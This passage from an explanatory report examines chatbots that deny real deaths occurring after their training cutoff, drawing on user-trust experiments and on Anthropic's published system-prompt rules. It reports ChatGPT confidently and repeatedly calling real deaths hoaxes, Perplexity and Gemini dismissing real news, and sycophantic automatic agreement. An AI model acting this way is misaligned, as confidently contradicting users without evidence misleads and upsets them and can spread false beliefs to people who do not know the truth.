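For the control group, the system answered about 70 per cent of questions correctly, and its confidence was usually lower when it was wrong. Another group saw ten such questions, then five wrong answers with a stated confidence of 70 to 100 per cent, then 45 more ordinary questions. After those five answers, this group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group. It judged the answers correctly 78 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent.

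The researchers also varied the number of confidently wrong answers:

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Later earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 118¢ |

After five such answers, bets showed no recovery by the end of the game. The effect of a single such answer was small enough to be due to chance, so one denied death may do little lasting damage. But ChatGPT repeated its denial to both Abernathy and the Irish columnist, and a repeated denial may be more like several errors than one. The game took less than seven minutes on average, which is too short to show whether distrust lasts for days. The researchers suggest that longer gaps between uses might weaken the distrust.

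The system's confidence in its wrong answers appears to have mattered more than how many it gave. On average, the control group would have seen about 18 wrong answers and the group with five confident errors about 21, but only the control group learned to bet more. People can evidently keep trusting a system that is often wrong if it signals when it may be wrong.

Too little confidence also reduced participants' earnings. Another group saw five right answers with a stated confidence of only 10 to 40 per cent. Its bets fell by less than those of the group that saw confident errors, but it later earned nearly as little, 4.2 cents a question compared with 4.0. The control group earned 5.2 cents. An assistant that expressed doubt about every death, including those well before its cutoff, would therefore make its warnings less useful. Confidence was shown as a percentage in these tests, and people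 may respond differently to a sentence such as "I can't confirm this".

Distrust also spread between subjects. When the confident errors concerned only mathematics or only trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and 0.53 cents on the other. Some of this spread is reasonable, because a user who learns that an assistant sounds certain when it is wrong has less reason to rely on its tone on other subjects. But in the experiment the system returned to its earlier reliability after the errors, and participants, who had no way to know this, lost money by staying cautious.

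### Assistants that argue for a wrong answer

Most people who argue with a chatbot about a death can check a newspaper. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such outside information matters. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability. Each then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer.

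In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the student, and it changed the student's mind 95 per cent of the time if it had always been right before, 80 per cent if it had been right half the time, and 61 per cent if it had always been wrong.

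The students had therefore learned from the assistant's record, but it could still persuade most of them after four wrong answers in a row, probably because they were unsure about the last question. They had answered the first four confidently, and on those the always-wrong assistant's success rate had fallen from 56 to 35 per cent. A user who catches an assistant denying a famous death may likewise still believe it about a subject she doesn't know well.

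Students who received no feedback did not learn to distrust the assistant. In the four experiments, people who received feedback followed helpful assistants 67 per cent of the time and unhelpful ones 21 per cent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, and the researchers concluded that the two kinds of assistant were equally persuasive.

Participants in the fourth experiment also followed language models more often than human advisers (83 versus 65 per cent). The reluctance that Dietvorst and his colleagues found may therefore not apply to chatbots, which can explain their answers and argue for them. However, GPT-4.5 was instructed to persuade, so these figures probably overstate the influence of an assistant that is simply mistaken.

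Contradiction can also change people's minds without a long argument. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants who made a choice and then saw an AI system disagree switched to its answer 48 per cent of the time when it was right and 34 per cent when it was wrong. Disagreement therefore does not always reduce trust in the system, and it can also reduce people's confidence in themselves.

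### What makes a denied death unusual

A user who knows about a death can tell at once that the denial is false. She cannot do this with most errors, because people often ask chatbots about things they do not know. The experiments most strongly support the importance of this difference. Students learned from an assistant's record only when they had feedback, and a user who has read an obituary already has that feedback. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly found that participants noticed contradictions and invented facts in a model's reasoning more often than omissions. Contradictions and invented facts reduced their trust, while omissions had little effect on it.

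Judging by the betting game, the model's confidence should make the damage worse. ChatGPT told Abernathy that any report of Cheney's death was "almost certainly" satire or misinformation, comparable to a confidence score above 90 per cent. If it had said that it could not confirm the death, its reply would have been closer to the control condition, in which the system's confidence was usually low when it was wrong.

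A denial also implies that the user is lying or confused, and none of these experiments tested that implication's effect. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (2024) lists "gaslighting" and loss of trust among the experiences people may have with conversational agents, but gaslighting can cover many things besides denied news. The implication might make users angrier without reducing their trust in the assistant any more than the false statement alone would. It might also make them doubt themselves, as it briefly did the Irish columnist. People in Jones's first experiment were easier to persuade when they had been less sure of their original answer, so someone who had only half heard the news would be more likely to doubt it.

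The death may also be painful for the user. The experiments used trivia, physics puzzles and business students, so they provide almost no evidence about grief. In the BBC's workshops, many people said an error on a sensitive or fast-moving story seemed more like misinformation than a mistake. This suggests the subject affects how people judge an error, but the errors participants saw did not concern anyone they were mourning.

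Researchers could study these features by asking people to tell an assistant about a recent death they already know of. The assistant would accept the claim, say that it cannot confirm it, deny it politely, or deny it and suggest that the user fell for a hoax. Participants would then decide whether to follow the assistant's advice on other recent news and on subjects where it is known to be reliable. Their loss of trust would be largely justified if they rejected its advice only on recent news, but excessive if they also rejected good advice on the other subjects.

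### Whether an apology restores trust

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot made an error, and then either the chatbot itself, a web page or an expert chatbot corrected it. All three corrected participants' beliefs equally well, but only the self-correction preserved the chatbot's credibility, and some participants still trusted it slightly less than before. When a model denies a death, the user usually has to supply the correction, so the model's admission afterwards may do less to preserve trust.

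Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked people to compare apologies from chatbots. People generally preferred apologies that explained the error, though they had no clear preference when the chatbot had invented something. A model that has denied a death can explain the error briefly and accurately by saying that its training ended before the person died. But the study measured which apology people preferred, not whether they trusted the chatbot afterwards.

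Experiments with robots have produced conflicting results on whether a robot should take responsibility for an error or blame outside circumstances. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which summarises earlier work, robots that apologised and took responsibility regained more trust than robots that denied it, and denial was sometimes worse than no response. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment in which blaming outside circumstances worked best. A training cutoff could count as either the model's own failing or an outside circumstance, so these results do not settle how to describe it. They do suggest that trust is harder to regain when a model keeps insisting it is right, as ChatGPT did with the Irish columnist.

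Agreeing with every correction would not solve the problem. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which examines users' posts about ChatGPT, finds that people who want accuracy see automatic agreement as a reason to doubt ChatGPT. It gave Blum that reason when it immediately accepted her correction about Kirk.

### Users who lose no trust

Some people find these episodes funny. The Irish Times column is comic, and its writer jokes that ChatGPT may next deny that the pope is a Catholic. She also calls the chatbot "outrageously wrong", so her amusement doesn't mean she still trusts it about popes. She wanted a comic photograph, and the mistake wasted only a few minutes of her time.

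People may also keep using an assistant they do not fully trust. Users interviewed for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) described chatbots as so helpful that occasional errors did not put them off. One American participant said a small chance of a wrong answer was "worth the risk" if the consequences were minor. This is reasonable when choosing an album, and could also be reasonable for someone who has just seen the assistant deny a death, provided she checks recent news elsewhere.

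These errors are a greater danger to people who do not know the truth. A user who has not heard that Varnholt died may ask whether a report of her death is real. If the assistant calls it a hoax, the user may be relieved, believe the answer and trust the assistant more because it seemed to protect them from a rumour. In Jones's first experiment, an assistant that had been right four times then persuaded students of a false answer in 96 per cent of cases, although this result comes from only 24 students.

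Users are also unlikely to check everything. In the BBC and Ipsos survey, 64 per cent instinctively agreed that it was important to watch for errors in AI content, but only 38 per cent instinctively said they would question an AI summary. Some workshop participants assumed that a machine would make fewer mistakes than a person.

Complaints and falling trust are therefore poor measures of the harm that denials do. If a company relied on user ratings, the fan who had read the obituary might rate the denial badly, but the fan who now believes that Varnholt is alive might rate it well.

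## What developers tell their models to do

Some developers have noticed that their models deny real events and have written instructions against it. The best public record of these instructions is the dated system prompts that Anthropic publishes for the Claude apps. Readers can compare what the company told successive models to do when a user reports something missing from the model's training data.

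These instructions do not show whether the models follow them, and the removal of a line is weak evidence that a model's behavior has changed. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that Anthropic had dropped a line telling Claude to avoid words such as "genuinely" and "honestly". He presumed that the new model no longer overused them. Three months later, the same line was back in Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5.

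### How Anthropic's rule has changed

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 came out within weeks of each other in autumn 2025, and both have a reliable knowledge cutoff at the end of January 2025, but Anthropic gave them different rules. It told Haiku 4.5 to neither agree with nor deny claims about later events, and to tell users that it cannot know whether they are true. It told Sonnet 4.5 to search the web when somebody asks or tells it about later events.

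Anthropic also told Sonnet 4.5 to be "especially careful to search" when asked about binary events, which either happened or did not. Anthropic's examples are deaths, elections, appointments and major incidents. Deaths come first, which suggests that the company had seen or expected mistakes about them.

Another line told Sonnet 4.5 not to make overconfident claims about search results or the lack of them. Other companies' products have made both mistakes. Gemini treated real search results as simulated, and Perplexity insisted that there was no announcement of Chuck Norris's death.

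The later prompts for Opus 5, Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) all return to neutrality:

| Model and prompt | Reliable cutoff (end of month) | What to do with a claim about a later event | What to do about search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | January 2025 | Look it up | Search, taking special care over deaths |
| Haiku 4.5, 2025 | January 2025 | Neither agree nor deny | Tell the user it can be turned on |
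| Opus 5, 24 July 2026 | May 2026 | Neither confirm nor deny what it can't verify without search | Direct the user to it |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | June 2026 | The same | Direct the user to it |
| Opus 4.7, 9 November 2026 | January 2026 | The same | Direct the user to it |

Anthropic may have had both rules all along, one for chats with web search on and one for chats with it off. The dates alone make it look as if the company told its models to search in 2025 and then stopped, but this is probably a misreading. Anthropic explains on its index page that, for current models, it publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with search off. It uses other, unpublished versions when search is on. Haiku 4.5's rule also seems meant for chats without search, since the model has to tell users that they can turn search on.

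Anthropic has slightly loosened the wording of the neutral rule. It tells Haiku 4.5 that it "can't know either way" about later events, but tells Opus 5 that it "often" can't, and Opus 5 has to stay neutral only on claims it cannot verify without search. The assistant's second reply in the Varnholt conversation would depend on whether a pasted newspaper obituary counts as verification, which Anthropic does not specify.

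In its prompts, Anthropic also tells its models to watch for users who are losing touch with reality and to avoid reinforcing their beliefs. A model that treats Pope Francis as alive could mistake a user who keeps insisting that he has died for one of these people. The 2025 prompts for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had no safeguard against that mistake, but Anthropic tells Opus 4.7, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 that reasonable disagreements with Claude are not detachment from reality. The company does not explain the addition, so any connection with denials of recent news is a guess.

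### Facts that Anthropic added by hand

The prompts for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 also state that Donald Trump defeated Kamala Harris in the 2024 election and took office on 20 January 2025, and instruct Claude to mention this only when relevant. The note looks unnecessary because both events happened before the models' cutoff, though the inauguration was only 11 days before it.

Anthropic kept the statement about Trump's presidency in the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. According to Willison, the model would otherwise have denied that Trump was president, because of its cutoff date combined with its knowledge that Trump had falsely claimed to win the 2020 election. Its training data included many articles calling that claim false, and the model apparently treated his 2024 victory as false too.

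Willison does not describe a test of this explanation, and Anthropic doesn't give a reason for the note. But according to Anthropic's support page, Opus 4.6's training data ends in August 2025, about seven months after the inauguration. If the note was still necessary, older information can outweigh a newer fact that contradicts it, even when the training data continues for months after the event. Anthropic removed the note for Opus 4.7, and Willison attributes the removal to that model's later cutoff of January 2026.

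Opus 5's prompt has a more detailed notice about the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It gives the dates, links to Anthropic's statement, and explains that the events came after the model's training data, so Claude knows of them only from the notice. Anthropic tells Claude to confirm them "accurately and matter-of-factly" and, when it can search, to look for newer information because things may have changed. The notice therefore gives Claude the explanation that Gemini missed when reasoning about dates in 2025, which is that time has passed since its training.

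Anthropic kept the notice in later updates, including the 9 November update in its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026). But it left the notice out of the Opus 4.7 prompt of the same date, although that model's cutoff is four months earlier. A user who asks Opus 4.7 about the suspension with search off can expect an answer based only on the neutral rule. Fable 5.1's prompt also lacks the notice. That model's training data runs to the end of June, so it covers the suspension but not the two models' return on 1 July.

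These notices should usually work, because they give the model the missing fact in every conversation. They also come from the developer, so the model has less reason to treat them as a prank. The suspension notice should be especially easy to accept, since Opus 5 probably had little or no stored information about two models released after its cutoff. In *FutureBench*, models mostly answered correctly about unfamiliar events after reading a true passage. A death notice has to override a strong memory of the person as living, just as the election notice had to override what Opus 4.6 had learned about 2020.

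Anthropic could not write a similar notice for every death. Zubiaga's collection contained about 767 widely tweeted deaths a year. The notice about the suspension is roughly 140 words long, so a notice of that length for each death would add more than 100,000 words a year to the prompt. A list of only names and dates would add perhaps 4,000 words a year, and Anthropic's prompts are already thousands of words long.

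But a short list would leave out less famous people and anyone who had died since the last update. A model might also treat a person's absence from the list as evidence that he was alive, and so deny his death more confidently. The developer would have to check every entry, because a hoax on the list would reach all its users with the developer's authority.

### Instructions outside the Claude apps

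Products that other companies build through Anthropic's API do not receive these rules and notices, so Brave had to fix its Leo assistant itself. The quickest fix was to change Leo's system prompt, since Brave could not retrain Claude or Qwen.

The Brave staff member who announced the change expected it only to reduce the denials of Charlie Kirk's killing. That was realistic, because Claude had made the same denials in its official chat service, where Anthropic's instructions normally apply. A National Catholic Register journalist also got a denial from Claude on 31 October 2025, after Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 with instructions about events after their training data ends. Neither account specifies which model answered or whether search was on. If it was Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, it did not follow its instructions, since Anthropic had told one to search and the other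 not to deny such claims.

The same comparison is not possible for ChatGPT or Gemini. Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, but its general principles reveal less about particular failures than a system prompt instruction written to fix one of them.

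Even for Claude, the published text is incomplete. Willison points out that it omits the descriptions of the model's tools. When he asked Opus 4.7 to list them, it named 23, including one for searching the web. He later asked Fable 5.1 about a rule he could not find in its published prompt. It replied that the core prompt is followed by blocks of text for whichever features are on, including guidelines for web search and citations (Willison, 2026, *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*).

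A model can be wrong about its own instructions, but Anthropic's index page confirms that unpublished versions exist. These unpublished versions probably contain the rules that matter most after a public figure dies, such as when to search and how much to trust the results.

### What each remedy can fix

**Stating the date.** Anthropic's 2025 prompts gave the date twice, in a sentence near the beginning and again in the passage about the cutoff. In Fable 5.1's prompt, Willison found it only in the cutoff passage, a few lines from the end. He thinks this makes sense because of caching, which saves computing by reusing the processing of text that stays the same between conversations. When the date changes, any text after it has to be processed again, so putting the date near the end lets the company reuse most of that processing.

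The remaining instruction is for Claude to answer as a highly informed person from June 2026 would if they were talking to someone from the current date. This is more useful than the current date alone because it also gives the model its training cutoff. Many models are wrong about their cutoffs and could not otherwise estimate how much news they have missed.

However, this wording could lead a model to deny later events. When Asai and colleagues told a model to act as if its knowledge ended in an earlier year, it denied most events after that year. Anthropic's version adds that the other person comes from a later date, which implies that some news will be unfamiliar to the model. Nobody appears to have tested whether that addition is enough to prevent denials, and stating a date may not change the year the model implicitly assumes.

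**Searching first.** Of these remedies, only a search can supply the missing fact about any death, however recent, even if the developer hasn't heard of it. Without specific instructions, assistants are inconsistent about when to search. Anthropic left less to Sonnet 4.5's judgement by naming deaths in its prompt as a subject to search for.

The special care applies when somebody *asks* about a death, but the Varnholt user only mentioned one. The broader rule about events that users mention to Claude covers her remark if the model recognises it as news. An assistant that searched after every such remark would be slower and cost more to run. The developer could instead require a search only before the model disputes a death, which would prevent most denials without affecting casual conversations.

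A newer model may have been trained on reports of deaths that its predecessor denied, but a new release does not always have newer training data. Anthropic's support page gives January 2026 as the end of the training data for Opus 4.7, the later Opus 4.8, and Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. If Opus 4.7 denied a death that happened in March 2026, switching to Fable 5 probably would not have helped, because its training data also ended before the death.

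Older models also stay in use. The same page still listed Claude Opus 3 at least 33 months after that model's training data ended in August 2023. The latest update in Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) is dated 9 November 2026, 647 days after that model's reliable cutoff.

An instruction to use neutral wording needs no search tool or list of events, so it covers a little-known singer as well as a pope. This makes it a sensible minimum for a company whose users can switch search off. It changes what the model asserts without giving it any new information, and the wording can sound odd to someone who knows that the person has died.

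### Three replies to the same message

In her first message, the Varnholt user mentioned the singer's death and asked which album to try next. If web search is off but she can turn it on, the assistant could reply in three ways:

- *Denial:* "Try *Harbour Lights*, which is close to the early records. Elsa Varnholt is alive, though, so you have probably seen one of the hoaxes that go round about celebrities."
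- *Neutrality:* "I can neither confirm nor deny that Elsa Varnholt has died, because my knowledge ends in May 2026. You can turn on web search for current information. As for albums, *Harbour Lights* is close to the early records."
- *Provisional acceptance:* "I'm sorry to hear that. I'd play *Harbour Lights* next, since it is close to the early records. Her death is more recent than my training, so if you turn on web search I can look up the news and any tributes."

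| Reply | If Varnholt has died | If the report is a hoax |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | False, and it blames the user for the mistake | Correct by luck |
| Neutrality | Accurate but distant | Accurate, and it gives her a reason to check |
| Provisional acceptance | Accurate, and it answers the message she sent | It repeats her mistake but offers a way to discover it |

Of the three replies, only the denial contradicts the user without evidence. If accuracy is all that counts, the neutral reply is the safest, because the assistant asserts nothing about the singer. But the user did not ask for confirmation, and the assistant treats her remark as doubtful before it discusses the album. The reply can also sound evasive, because people associate "neither confirm nor deny" with press officers who have something to hide.

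The same formula would sound even stranger if the Irish columnist had received it about Pope Francis, ten months after a funeral broadcast worldwide. The neutral rule treats a death that has been widely accepted for months the same way as a rumour from this morning.

A model could follow Anthropic's published rule without sounding like this. The company also tells Claude to mention its cutoff only when relevant, and the cutoff hardly matters to the choice of an album. The assistant could recommend *Harbour Lights* without mentioning the death, which would be acceptable here, if a little cold. But if it added that Varnholt "still tours every summer", it would contradict the user without explicitly denying the death. A rule about confirming and denying does not specify which tense to use, and a model drafting a tribute has to choose one.

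The sentence about the informed person from the cutoff month fits provisionally accepting a claim better than staying neutral. If someone from six months later told such a person that a singer had died, she would normally believe it and perhaps ask what had happened, rather than say she could neither confirm nor deny it.

Companies still have good reasons to prefer neutrality. Willison describes a popular trick of pressing a model for a one-word answer on a controversial subject and publishing a screenshot, and Anthropic has added an instruction against it. A screenshot in which Claude appears to confirm the death of a living president would be at least as embarrassing, and could spread a hoax. When a user asks whether somebody has died and search is off, the model has no report to accept, so it should answer neutrally.

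Provisional acceptance suits the more common kind of remark, in which the user takes the death for granted. Such a remark is usually good evidence of the death, because real deaths accumulate after a cutoff while hoaxes fade. The rule would have to be limited to changes that could have happened since the cutoff. Otherwise the model might also accept anything else a user says with confidence, such as that Varnholt was born in Oslo.

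A developer could combine the two approaches in a short instruction: "If the person mentions a death or other event that may have happened after your cutoff, do not dispute it from memory. Treat it as probably true and help with the request. If they ask whether it happened, or want text to publish, search first. If you cannot search, tell them you could not check." Under this instruction, ChatGPT could have put Leo XIV in the columnist's photograph. It could also have edited Petersen's article about Charlie Kirk and marked the dates for him to verify.
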